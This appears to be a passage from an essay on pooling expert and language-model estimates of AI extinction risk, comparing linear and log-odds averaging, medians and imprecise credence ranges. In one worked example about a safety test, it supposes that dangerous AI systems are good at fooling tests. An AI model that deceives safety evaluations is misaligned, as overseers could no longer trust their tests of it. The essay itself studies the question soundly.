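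This let Kauk separate lasting differences between models and settings from noise, the variation from one run to the next, much as one would with experts. Lasting differences accounted for about 54% of the variance in single answers and noise for about 46%. Averaging five runs raised the share from lasting differences to 85%.

After averaging, the models' answers were close together, with a median of 10% and the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of researchers' answers to the same question ran from 0 to 70%. The models' standard deviation was 4.6 points, a fifth of the researchers'. Answers from models released since March 2026 were even closer together than those from older models. At the default settings, 88% of the models' answers gave loss of control as the most likely cause.

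Treating the models' answers as a consensus of 241 more experts would be a mistake. The usual formula gives their average an expected error of 0.3 points, but it assumes independent judgments. Language models learn from overlapping collections of human writing, which probably include the published surveys, and their developers then train them further in similar ways. The models mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. A modest reasoner who added them to the researchers' answers would therefore count many of the same human opinions twice.

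Not all of Kauk's results look like simple copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Longer reasoning left the best guess almost unchanged but raised the upper end of the range. Kauk considers the possibility that newer models know something about their own abilities, but says the data do not show this. He used only one prompt, in English, so the study cannot show whether a list of rare events would make the models' estimates fall sharply, as it did with Karger's respondents.

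Even a well-informed average would not resolve the researchers' disagreement, because averaging opinions does not explain why people hold them or show which are mistaken. But it can easily hide the disagreement. Someone who asks several chatbots for the risk of extinction will probably get a figure near 10% from most of them, and may mistake that for agreement among the researchers.

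## Averaging the answers into one probability

Someone who defers to ten experts and wants a single credence needs a rule for combining their answers. Statisticians and philosophers call this *pooling*. The most familiar rules are the mean and the median, and the main alternative is an average of the log-odds. For the ten-answer panel, these rules give results ranging from 0 to 16.3%.

### The mean as uncertainty about whom to follow

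A *linear pool* is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. One way to arrive at it is to suppose that exactly one expert's probability is the right one to adopt, and that the modest reasoner doesn't know whose. Let wᵢ be their credence that it is expert i's, and let pᵢ be expert i's extinction estimate. If expert i is the one to follow, the credence in extinction should be pᵢ. By the ordinary rules of probability, the credence of someone who doesn't yet know whom to follow is

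deferent credence = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where the weights add up to 1. With a weight of 0.1 on each member of the ten-answer panel, this is the ordinary mean, 16.3%. The weights can also differ. A modest reasoner who trusts the expert who answered 80% twice as much as each of the others arrives at 22%.

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends averaging probabilities by arguing that it is exactly right when one source gives well-judged probabilities, the others add nothing useful, and you can't tell which source is the good one.

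For a single decision, a modest reasoner who pools linearly should treat the two panels alike. Suppose extinction would be a loss of 1,000 units, and a precaution would remove the risk entirely at a loss of 150 units. With the unanimous panel, the expected loss without the precaution is 163 units, so the precaution is worth taking. With the ten-answer panel, the expected loss ranges from 0 units if the most optimistic experts are right to 800 if the most pessimistic one is, but the average is again 163, so the precaution is still worth taking. Only the mean of the possible probabilities matters, because expected loss is proportional to probability.

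Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, objected to the idea of probabilities of probabilities in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He argued that a person who is unsure which probability to adopt can average the candidates and use the result as a single probability, so the second layer is unnecessary. He also worried about a regress, since a person could be unsure of the second layer too and would then need a third.

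### Where the disagreement still matters

The philosopher Brian Skyrms defended these second-order probabilities in "Higher Order Degrees of Belief" (1980). Two people with the same credence can be right to react differently to the same new evidence because their second-order probabilities differ.

An event that can happen more than once shows this most easily. Suppose ten engineers estimate the chance that a new type of machine will break down in its first year, and their answers match the ten-answer panel. An outsider who trusts them equally has a credence of 16.3% that the first machine will break down. If it does, the engineers who gave high figures look more credible, and the outsider's credence that a second machine will break down rises to 52%. If the first machine survives, that credence falls to 9%. Had all ten engineers been certain of 16.3%, the outsider would have stayed at 16.3%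 in either case. The outsider should even bet differently before any machine has run. The chance that the first two machines both break down is 8.6% with the divided engineers and 2.7% with the unanimous ones. (This assumes that, at any given breakdown rate, one machine's failure doesn't affect another's.)

James Joyce, another philosopher, distinguishes the *balance* of evidence from its *weight* in "How Probabilities Reflect Evidence" (2005). The balance is how far the evidence favours a claim, and it shows in the credence itself. The weight is how much evidence there is, and it tends to show in how resilient the credence is to new evidence. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias and someone who has seen it land heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses can both have a credence of 0.5 in heads, but ten heads in a row should move the first person much further.

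For extinction, we can measure how much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing whom to follow. Count extinction as 1 and survival as 0. For someone with credence p, the variance of this outcome is p(1 − p), which is also the squared error they should expect if they forecast p. At 16.3% it is 0.136, whichever panel the figure came from. For the ten-answer panel it divides into two parts:

0.136 = 0.077 + 0.059.

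The first part, 0.077, is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the ten experts. It is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, after the modest reasoner learned whose probability to adopt. The second part, 0.059, is the variance of the ten answers, and learning whom to follow would remove it. So about 43% of the uncertainty is about which expert to follow. The second part is zero for the unanimous panel.

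This affects how much it is worth paying for research. The precaution in the earlier example costs 150 units. Someone who could first find out which expert's probability to adopt would buy the precaution only if that expert had answered 20%, 40% or 80%. Otherwise they would go without it and accept an expected loss of at most 100 units. Their average cost would fall from 150 units to 68, so the information is worth up to 82 units to them.

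These figures are an upper limit, because they are based on the assumption that every difference between the answers is a real disagreement that someone could settle. If some of the spread is reporting error, there is less to learn. And if nobody can learn anything useful before the decision, Savage's objection holds and the modest reasoner can ignore the spread.

### The log-odds pool and the power of a zero

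The *log-odds pool* is the average of the experts' log-odds, turned back into a probability. An equivalent method is to multiply all n experts' odds and take the nth root, so many people call the result the geometric mean of odds. If two experts answer 10% and 50%, their odds are 1/9 and 1. The square root of the product is 1/3, which corresponds to a probability of 25%, whereas the mean of the two probabilities is 30%.

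Under this rule, a single expert who answers 0 makes the pool 0, whatever the other nine believe, because odds of zero make the whole product zero. An answer of 100% likewise makes the pool 100%, and if a panel contains both answers, the pool is undefined. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) therefore defines this kind of pooling only for people who give every possibility a probability above zero. In the 2023 survey, at least one in twenty respondents answered 0 to the general extinction question, so the log-odds pool of the raw answers is 0.

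The usual remedy is to replace each zero with a small number, but the result then depends on which number.

| Rule for the ten-answer panel | Zeros kept | Zeros replaced by 0.1% | Zeros replaced by one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 16.3% | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Log-odds pool | 0 | 4.4% | 1.1% |

The ten answers give no reason to prefer one replacement for the zeros over another, yet the choice changes the log-odds pool by a factor of four. Leaving the zeros out gives 10.7%, but it excludes the two most optimistic members of the panel.

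The median avoids the problem, because any number below 5% has the same effect on it as 0. No majority of the panel would want to raise or lower it, either. That makes it a good description of the group, and a sensible choice when some answers are probably careless. It is harder to justify as a credence, because someone unsure which of ten experts to follow has no reason to act as if the middle one were certainly right.

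### What each rule preserves

Another way to choose a rule is to list the properties it should have and see which rules have them. Christian Genest and James Zidek reviewed this approach for statisticians in 1986. Elkin and Pettigrew conclude in their 2025 survey, *Opinion Pooling*, that no single rule suits every occasion, because the desirable properties conflict. Two of these properties distinguish the linear pool from the log-odds pool.

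The first is *eventwise independence*, which means that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, a group has opinions about a coin toss and about global temperatures, and its credence in heads shouldn't depend on what its members think about the climate. Dietrich and List cite a theorem that, with more than two possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that have this property and also adopt the experts' opinions when they agree about everything.

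*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which averaging log odds produces probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Exactly one of three events must happen. Each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. By symmetry, the pooled probability of each event ought to be one third. Averaging the log odds separately for each event gives 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. Taking the median gives 25% for each, for a total of 75%.

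In the discussion below the essay, a defender of log-odds suggests scaling the results up until they add to 100%. The essay's author replies that the probability of the first event would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two. This is a practical problem for extinction estimates. Suppose one expert gives 1% to extinction, 9% to permanent disempowerment and 90% to neither, and a second expert swaps the first two figures. Both put the total risk at 10%. If someone pools the three outcomes geometrically and scales them up, as Dietrich and List's version of the rule requires, each bad outcome gets 3.1% and the total risk comes to about 6%, which neither expert believes. If the experts had estimated only the combined risk, the same rule would have given 10%.

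The second property is *external Bayesianity*. Suppose all the experts learn the same new fact and agree on how strongly it supports each possibility. A rule has this property if the modest reasoner gets the same result by pooling the experts' updated answers as by pooling their old answers and then updating. The log-odds pool has the property because the evidence adds the same amount to every expert's log-odds and therefore to their average.

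A linear pool with fixed weights gives different results depending on whether the experts update on new evidence before or after their answers are pooled. Suppose the ten-answer panel learns something that is four times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't. If the experts update first, their mean rises to 29%. If the modest reasoner pools first and then updates, the result is 44%. With the zeros set at 0.1%, the log-odds pool goes from 4.4% to about 16% in either order.

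Elkin and Pettigrew explain why the order of pooling and updating could matter, using the example of a company board that is liable if its collective credence in some harm was above a certain threshold. The verdict would be arbitrary if it depended on that order. Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure, but not as a way of getting closer to the truth.

That seems too harsh, since the linear pool fails the test only because its weights stay fixed. A modest reasoner who is unsure whom to follow should give more weight to the experts who found the new fact less surprising. With the weights updated this way, both routes lead to 44%. The log-odds pool passes the test by giving every expert the same influence however well their views predicted the evidence, and it isn't obvious that a modest reasoner should want that.

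Both properties concern experts who have the same information. If each expert has private evidence, a good rule may have to give a probability outside the range of their answers. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who both started at 50%, found independent evidence against a claim, and ended at 25%. Someone who combines their evidence should end at 10%. If both had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the combined figure would be 50%. Dietrich and List therefore recommend multiplying probabilities instead of averaging them when the experts' information doesn't overlap. But the method requires a common starting point, and the surveys have no question about what AI researchers believed before they looked at the evidence. The researchers have also mostly read the same public research, so an average is the more natural choice.

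### Which average suits extinction

Much of the case for the log-odds pool comes from its record on questions that have been settled. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared ways of combining forecasts from about 1,300 people on 69 questions about world politics. Averaging log-odds beat both the mean and the median. A later comparison used about 850 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and scored each rule by its average squared error, which is 0 for perfect forecasts. When recent forecasts counted for more, the error was 0.116 for the log-odds pool, 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. Without that weighting, the errors rose to 0.130, 0.134 and 0.138 respectively, so giving recent forecasts more weight reduced the error more than switching between rules did.

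These results are a good reason to average log-odds on a forecasting site, but a weak reason to average extinction estimates that way. The Metaculus comparison covered only probabilities from 1% to 99%, so it isn't evidence about how the rule handles the answers near zero that cause the problem here. The forecasters could also learn from their scores. And part of the advantage of averaging log-odds may come from the forecasters' underconfidence. If a crowd's forecasts are too close to 50%, any rule that pushes them toward 0 or 100% will score better.

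For the same reason, some forecasters *extremise* the pool by raising its odds to a power greater than 1. A power of 1.5 improved the forecasts on some Metaculus questions, and it would lower the panel's 4.4% to 1%. But extremising treats 50% as the starting point from which the experts have moved too little, and few people would start there on extinction.

Defenders of the log-odds pool also argue that the mean discards information. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance, while an insider with good evidence gives it 0.1%. The mean is about 5%, and it barely changes if the insider says 0.01% instead, whereas the log-odds pool falls from 1% to 0.3%. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a simulation that supports this argument. Each simulated expert sees a developing situation at a random moment, and those who see it later know more and tend to give more extreme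 probabilities. Nobody knows who saw it last. Averaging log-odds then does better than averaging probabilities because it gives the extreme answers more influence.

But an extreme answer isn't always a sign of knowledge. The essay's example is a sequence of twenty coin tosses. Someone with no special information gives any particular sequence less than one chance in a million. Someone who gives one sequence 10% is claiming to know something remarkable about the coin, even though 10% is the less extreme figure. Two examples from the discussion apply the same point to groups. Suppose nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten. The tenth is confused, and the mean of 1% is absurd. Now suppose the question is whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people who judge only by the sequence's length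 might say one in 100 million. The tenth says one in ten, having looked the sequence up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The numbers are the same in both cases, so you need to know about the people who gave them to tell which average is sensible.

We have no clear reason to think that the AI researchers who gave the lowest answers are the best informed. In the 2023 survey, the median answer was higher among those who had thought a lot about the subject.

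The choice also depends on which errors a person most wants to avoid. Someone who picks at random between the two experts' answers, 10% and 50%, has an expected squared error of 0.53 if the event happens and 0.13 if it doesn't. Adopting the mean, 30%, lowers both figures by 0.04, and no other answer guarantees as large an improvement. Another possible penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which is much larger for confident mistakes. Under that penalty, the log-odds pool, 25%, gives the largest guaranteed improvement. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden proved a general version of this correspondence between penalties and averages.

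A person deciding whether to pay for a precaution usually cares about expected loss, which is proportional to the probability, and this favours the linear pool. Suppose one surveyor puts the chance that a building will collapse tonight at 50%, and another says one in ten trillion. Averaging their log-odds gives about one in three million, low enough to sleep there. But at least one surveyor must be badly wrong, and a guest who can't tell which one is wrong should leave. Even people who normally recommend averaging log-odds make an exception for estimates that come from incompatible assumptions.

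The case for the linear pool seems stronger for someone who can't tell which AI researchers to believe.

The researchers' answers differ too much for all of them to be small misreadings of one shared belief, and wrongly dismissing the worried researchers could do great harm. Pooling the log-odds would be the better choice if most of the spread turned out to be reporting error of equal size in both directions on the log-odds scale.

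### An attempt to dissolve the risk

Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) put the best estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 1.6%, far below what most people who study the risk believed. The essay is a good test of these rules because its low figure comes largely from the choice of average.

Bates surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk. They estimated the probability of each of six steps toward catastrophe, adapted from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The steps include strong incentives to build advanced AI, difficulty in giving it the right goals, and a failure to contain it once it seeks power. Respondents estimated each step's probability assuming that the earlier steps had happened, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the overall risk. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, in each case picking a respondent's answer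 at random for every step and multiplying the six answers.

Just over half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while about one in twenty gave 50% or more. We should expect this lopsided result from multiplying probabilities. A single answer of 5% makes the whole product small, and the other answers can't raise it because none can exceed 100%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that "means are misleading" when estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

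The 1.6% figure is the average of the 5,000 results in log-odds, converted back to a probability. Their ordinary mean is 9.65%. Multiplying the mean answers to the six steps, without a simulation, gives 9.74%. These two means are nearly equal because the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. The simulation therefore spread the probability out without lowering its mean, and the drop to 1.6% came from averaging the log-odds.

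Critics objected that this is the wrong average for someone who treats the simulations as worlds we might live in. In 7.6% of them, the risk was above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least about 2.7 percentage points to the overall probability of catastrophe, which is already more than 1.6%. This objection is decisive if the simulations represent possible worlds. Bates could answer that they represent forecasts and that log-odds are the right way to average forecasts, but then the simulations don't show that we probably live in a low-risk world.

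Separately, mixing answers from different people lowered the combined estimates. If one respondent gives 10% to each of the six steps and another gives 99%, their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If we pick one of the two at random for each step, the mean falls to 2.6%, because hardly any simulations take all six answers from the pessimist. Real respondents were less consistent, but the effect was still large. When Bates kept each person's six answers together, the mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3% and the log-odds pool from 1.6% to 2.3%.

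The log-odds pool was also sensitive to a few extreme answers. To calculate odds, Bates had to replace answers of 0% with 1% and answers of 100% with 99%. After a reader asked about outliers, Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, and the pooled probability rose to about 7%.

Bates made a more lasting point about what to do with the spread when replying to critics, comparing the risk to faulty wiring. A buyer who hears that houses in a neighbourhood have a 10% chance of fire each year might buy expensive insurance. If the buyer then learns that one bad electrician's houses have a 50% chance and all the others 1%, the buyer should first find out who wired the house. This is the argument from the value of information again, and it holds whichever average we prefer. But it requires that the different answers correspond to something we could discover, and we can't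 tell that from a survey that collects only a single figure from each person.

The choice of pooling rule affects the result much more than the median does. If the two experts on the ten-answer panel who said 5% both change their answer to 10%, the median doubles, but the linear pool rises only from 16.3% to 17.3%, and the log-odds pool, with zeros set at 0.1%, from 4.4% to 5.1%. Switching between the two pools changes the deferring person's probability by about 12 percentage points, so two people who defer to the same experts and accept the same survey can still differ almost fourfold in their estimates of extinction risk.

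## Keeping a range instead of one number

Someone who sees no good reason to prefer one of these averages might instead keep all the experts' answers. An *imprecise credence* is a belief state represented by a set of probabilities instead of a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Each member has a precise probability for extinction and for everything else, and the committee's opinion is the collection of its members' opinions. Each member updates separately on new evidence, by the ordinary rules. If the ten-answer panel is the committee, its probability of extinction ranges from 0 to 80%.

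### Why anyone would want a range

The philosopher Isaac Levi argued for such sets in 1974, the statistician Peter Walley built a theory of statistical reasoning on them in 1991, and Joyce defended them in 2010. They object that a single number doesn't show the weight of the evidence behind it. The philosopher Adam Elga argues for a single number in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), but the paper contains a good example of the problem. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How confident should you be that the next object will also be toothpaste? Someone who answers 36%, say, seems to claim knowledge that nobody has in that situation.

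A range also lets a person be undecided rather than indifferent. The earlier precaution costs 150 units and removes the risk of losing 1,000. Someone whose credence in extinction is exactly 15% is indifferent about buying it, so a discount of one unit will persuade them. Someone whose range is 0 to 80% may have no preference at 150 units, and still have none at 149 or even 100. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks this indecision is sometimes the right response to thin evidence, and that people who force themselves to have precise preferences about everything are "not giving evidence its due".

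Many people seem to treat unknown odds differently from known ones. Daniel Ellsberg devised an experiment in which an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse. A range for blue from 0 to two thirds can fit both, given a suitable rule for making decisions. This is weak evidence about what is rational, though. Some later experiments found the pattern less common, and people may suspect that whoever offers a bet with hidden odds has rigged it.

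### What averaging throws away

Elkin and Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities* (2018), apply these ideas to disagreement. They say that people who average treat every disagreement as information that improves their estimate, when sometimes it should leave them less certain. But moving to 50% is no better, because it can discard what people agree on. If one forecaster puts the chance of rain at 80% and another at 90%, they agree that rain is much more likely than not, and a credence of 50% would lose that. Keeping the range from 80% to 90% preserves both the agreement and the disagreement.

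Averaging two people's probabilities can also make events look related when both people agree they aren't. In Elkin and Wheeler's main example, one meteorologist gives a 40% chance of rain tomorrow and a 20% chance that a biased coin will land heads. Another gives 55% for rain and 60% for heads. Both are sure that the coin has nothing to do with the weather. Averaging their probabilities for every combination of outcomes gives a 47.5% chance of rain, but this rises to 51% if the coin lands heads and falls to 45% if it lands tails. Someone who adopted the average would therefore pay to see the coin before forecasting the weather, which Elkin and Wheeler consider absurd. A set containing only the two original opinions avoids this problem, because neither meteorologist's chance of rain depends on the coin.

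The result is less absurd for someone who averages because they don't know whom to follow. The second meteorologist gave heads three times the probability that the first did, so seeing heads raises the second's share of the trust from 50% to 75%, and the second also expects more rain. The calculation goes wrong only if being right about coins is no evidence of being right about weather. Elkin and Wheeler describe a similar exception themselves. Two people know that a pair of urns have the same contents, either 99 red balls and one white or the reverse, and each is sure which. Once they discover that they disagree, a ball drawn from one urn is strong evidence of what the other contains. A modest reasoner who sees one AI researcher predict next year's systems well may likewise be right to trust that researcher more about extinction.

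Elkin and Wheeler also explain what it means to act on a range. Suppose a ticket pays €1 if it rains. Both meteorologists would buy it for less than 40 cents, and both would sell it for more than 55. At 47 cents, the first thinks buying is a mistake and the second thinks selling is. Someone with the range from 40% to 55% neither buys nor sells at that price. Elkin (2021), in *Regret Averse Opinion Aggregation*, argues that groups should follow this policy because no member will then regret the price of any trade. This suits two people who share a bank account. But a modest reasoner doesn't need to spare the experts regret, and declining to trade is also a choice that can turn out badly. Someone who goes without a precaution against extinction accepts the whole risk.

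### Pooling the panel into a set

Stewart and Ojea Quintana make a more general case for using sets of probabilities in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities* (2018). They follow Levi in distinguishing the agreement people look for before an investigation from the agreement they hope to reach by the end. At the start, people who disagree should keep what they all accept and suspend judgment on the rest. The ten-answer panel agrees only that the probability is no higher than 80%. Its average of 16.3% is not common ground, because nobody on the panel believes that number.

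Pooling into a set also keeps both of the properties that separated the linear pool from the log-odds pool. The range for extinction depends only on the experts' answers about extinction, and it is the same whether updating comes before or after pooling. With evidence four times as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't, the range runs from 0 to 94% in either order. Stewart and Ojea Quintana extend the result to some other kinds of updating in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*.

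A drawback of keeping a range is that consulting more experts can never make it narrower. The decision theorist Robert Nau objected that a larger group ought at least sometimes to give a more precise answer. Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that the more people there are, the less they will all agree on, and that a group should reduce its uncertainty by gathering evidence, not by pooling opinions. This is a fair answer for a group that wants a neutral starting point, but they distinguish that project from treating opinions as evidence, which is mostly what a modest reasoner wants to do. Someone who consults a hundred mycologists about a mushroom hopes to learn more than they would from ten.

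Defenders of sets disagree about whether to include the values between the experts' answers. Levi includes them because every weighted average of the answers is a possible compromise, so the panel's set would include 60%, a figure none of the ten gave. Elkin and Wheeler allow the set to leave them out, which keeps the coin irrelevant to the weather in their example. Neither version records how many experts gave each answer, so the set would be the same if one expert instead of two had said 0, or if ninety more had said 5%.

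### Who may be left out

One person can change a range drastically, because it depends on its most extreme members. If the expert who answered 80% had said 99% instead, the panel's mean would have risen by 1.9 points and the top of the range by 19. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine an expert who knows that the group will report a range and deliberately submits an extreme figure, leaving the group with a nearly useless range from 1% to 99%. They think such a person should have little influence, but a plain set doesn't assign weights to its members that could be reduced, and they know of no settled way to add them.

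The obvious way to narrow the range is to drop the most extreme answers. Dropping the highest and lowest answers from the ten-answer panel leaves a range of 0 to 40%. This halves the top of the range, but the bottom stays at 0 because two experts gave that answer. Dropping two answers from each end leaves 1% to 20%. In the 2023 survey, the middle 90% of answers to the general question ranged from 0 to 70%, so moderate trimming would still leave a very wide range.

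Dropping the highest and lowest answers excludes people for what they believe, which is awkward for someone who claims no ability to judge the question. An expert who answered 80% may be careless, or may be the only one who understands the danger. It would be better to exclude people for reasons other than their answers, such as misreading the question or having no relevant knowledge, but a survey that collects one number from each respondent rarely lets us identify those people. Someone who drops the extreme answers anyway is assuming that they are mostly mistakes, and should say so.

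A range of probabilities doesn't determine what to do without a decision rule, and Elkin and Pettigrew discuss two. *Maximality* rules out an option only if a single alternative is better on every probability in the set. With the range from 0 to 80%, this permits both buying and refusing the precaution at 150 units. It even permits refusing a precaution that costs one unit, because the precaution is a waste if the probability is 0. *Gamma-maximin* selects the option whose worst expected outcome across the set is best. Without the precaution, the worst expected loss is 800 units, so this rule recommends paying any price below 800. In this decision, someone who follows it acts as if the most worried expert were right, and dropping that expert's estimate halves the most they will pay.

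### When new evidence arrives

Suppose the panel learns something that is five times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't. An expert who put the probability of extinction at 80% had odds of 4 to 1, which become 20 to 1, or about 95%, while an expert who put it at 0 stays at 0. The range widens from 0–80% to 0–95%, and no amount of further evidence of this kind will raise the bottom. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*.

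Setting a floor above zero solves the problem. A range from 1% to 40% moves to about 5% to 77% on the same evidence. The new range is wider in percentage points, but the odds at the top are still 66 times the odds at the bottom. Evidence that multiplies all the odds in the range by the same factor shifts the whole range without changing that ratio.

The floor has to be a definite number, however. Suppose the set contains every probability above 0 and below 80%. After the evidence, the member that started at about 0.2% is at 1%, and members that started lower are at every figure between 0 and 1%, so the set still reaches down to 0. The choice of floor also makes a large difference. From a floor of 1%, three pieces of such evidence are enough to raise the bottom of the range above 50%, but it takes five from 0.1% and nine from one in a million. Choosing the floor is another form of the problem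 of what to put in place of the zeros in the log-odds pool. Elkin (2017), an advocate of imprecise probability, concedes in *Imprecise probability in epistemology* that the approach has shortcomings when people try to learn from experience.

The linear pool with updated weights handles the same evidence better, with its estimate rising from 16.3% to 49%. The combined weight of the two experts who answered 0 falls from 20% to 12%, while the weight of the expert who answered 80% rises from 10% to 25%. A plain set has no weights, so an expert whose view predicted the evidence badly still counts fully.

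New evidence can also turn a single number into a range, whatever the evidence is. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, called *dilation*, in 1993. Suppose two experts both put extinction at 10% but disagree about how likely a new AI system is to pass a safety test. One thinks the system has an 80% chance of passing if AI is going to cause extinction and 40% if it isn't, because dangerous systems are good at fooling tests. The other reverses the two figures.

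| | Before the test | If the system passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who thinks danger makes a pass likelier | 10% | 18% | 4% |
| Expert who thinks danger makes a pass less likely | 10% | 5% | 25% |
| Linear pool with updated weights | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Either test result turns agreement on 10% into a range, which leads to strange decisions under gamma-maximin. Before the test, a precaution that costs 120 units isn't worth buying, since the expected loss without it is 100. The worst-case expected loss rises to 182 units after a pass and 250 after a failure, so the person will buy the precaution whichever result they see. Because they know this in advance, they have a reason to pay up to 20 units not to hear the result. Someone who uses the linear pool stays at 10% and has no such reason.

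Defenders can reply that the set contained the disagreement about the test all along, and that the agreement on 10% hid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns for this reason that the lowest and highest probabilities are an incomplete summary of an imprecise belief. That seems right as a description of the belief, but the person would still pay to avoid free information unless they adopted a different rule for making decisions.

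### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that perfectly rational people have precise credences, because people who hold a range of credences can pass up a guaranteed gain. Suppose someone offers you two bets on a claim H, one immediately after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is guaranteed to gain $5.

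Bet A is attractive to anyone whose credence in H is below 60%, and Bet B to anyone whose credence is above 40%, so a person with a precise credence never refuses both. But suppose your range for H is the panel's, 0 to 80%. At 80%, Bet A has an expected loss of $5, and at 0%, Bet B has a certain loss of $10. If you judge each bet by its worst case, you will refuse both. Maximality also permits you to refuse both.

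Taking both bets is better than taking neither, but Elga argues that you can't avoid the problem by considering them together, because you decide about Bet B only after Bet A is settled. If you have refused A, you can either accept B or decline it and get nothing, and the range permits either. A rule that requires you to accept B because you refused A makes your choice depend on a bet that can no longer affect you. You could instead pick one probability from the range and always act on it. This would prevent the loss, but you would then behave just like someone with a precise credence, and the rest of the range would have no clear purpose.

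*Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* disputes Elga's principle about sequences of choices and points out that precise models have serious difficulties of their own with agnosticism. Many people also think it is sensible to make a plan and stick to it. Still, Elga's argument gives a modest reasoner with a wide range of probabilities good reason not to decide on precautions one at a time. Someone who judges each proposal by its own worst case could reject a set of measures that would leave them better off whatever happens.

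### Whether a range can be accurate

Another objection is that keeping a range doesn't make beliefs more accurate. Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, compares a fair coin with a mystery coin of unknown bias. Suppose the right response to the mystery coin is a range from 0 to 100% for heads. Any reasonable measure of accuracy treats heads and tails alike, so the range's score doesn't depend on how the coin lands, and neither does the score of a 50% credence. If the range scored higher than the 50% credence, it would also be the better response to the fair coin, which nobody believes. If it scored lower, a person who cared about accuracy would avoid it. So the two scores must be equal, and accuracy gives no reason to require the range.

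The accuracy of ranges is difficult to measure. Good measures for precise credences are *strictly proper*, meaning each person expects their own credence to score better than any other. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, draw on a theorem that no measure for ranges, or imprecise credences, has this property. Elkin and Pettigrew explain that, with any measure, some people with ranges would expect to do better by believing something else. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* adds that only some measures favour ranges, and only in combination with some decision rules. *Imprecise Epistemic Values and Imprecise Credences* replies that these arguments fail if imprecise credences are indeterminate, so that there is no fact about which precise credence a person has. The accuracy of that person's credence would then presumably be indeterminate too.

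Accuracy does support staying within the experts' range. If someone proposes 90% as the ten-answer panel's view, all ten experts will expect 80% to be more accurate. But for any figure from 0 to 80%, the experts at 0 will expect a higher figure to be less accurate, and the one at 80% will expect the same of a lower figure. Elkin and Pettigrew report a general theorem to this effect. It rules out figures outside the experts' range, but it doesn't help in choosing among the rest or show that a person should believe the whole range.

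### Thin evidence and a precise belief

Carr, in *Imprecise Evidence without Imprecise Credences* (2020), accepts that evidence can fail to support any particular number, leaving it indeterminate which credence a person ought to have, but denies that the credence itself must therefore be a range. Similarly, when a branch half hides a speed-limit sign, it may be unclear which speed the law requires, but a passing car is still travelling at a definite speed.

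In the panel's case, a modest reasoner can have a credence of 16.3% while admitting that the experts' answers don't single out that number. They keep their higher-order uncertainty separate from their credence in extinction. They can then take Elga's bets sensibly and learn from evidence without inertia. Kaplan would object that 16.3% is still falsely precise. That criticism is fair if they present the figure as what the evidence requires, but much less fair if they present it as the number they will act on.

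Whether to keep a range depends largely on whether there is a correct probability to be unsure about. Levi and Walley both distinguish not knowing the correct probability from there being none. The linear pool fits the first case, because the mixture behind it assumes that exactly one expert is the one to follow. If the researchers are all guessing without evidence, perhaps none of them should be followed. In that case, a range describes the situation more accurately than a single number does, though it still gives no guidance about what to do.

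### Grading the range

A set of probabilities can hold more information if some of its members count for more than others. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) describes a 1982 framework by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin that grades each probability in the set for reliability. A person considers only the sufficiently reliable probabilities and chooses the option with the best worst case among them. The philosopher Brian Hill has developed a related approach with nested sets. The person uses a small set for minor decisions and larger sets, in which they have more confidence, as the stakes rise.

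Trimming the ten-answer panel produces the nested ranges in the table. For each range, the table also shows which precautions against the loss of 1,000 units are settled, meaning that every probability in the range leads to the same verdict.

| Answers kept | Range | Buy if the cost is below | Refuse if the cost is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle two | 5% | 50 units | 50 units |
| Middle four | 2–10% | 20 units | 100 units |
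| Middle six | 1–20% | 10 units | 200 units |
| Middle eight | 0–40% | never settled | 400 units |
| All ten | 0–80% | never settled | 800 units |

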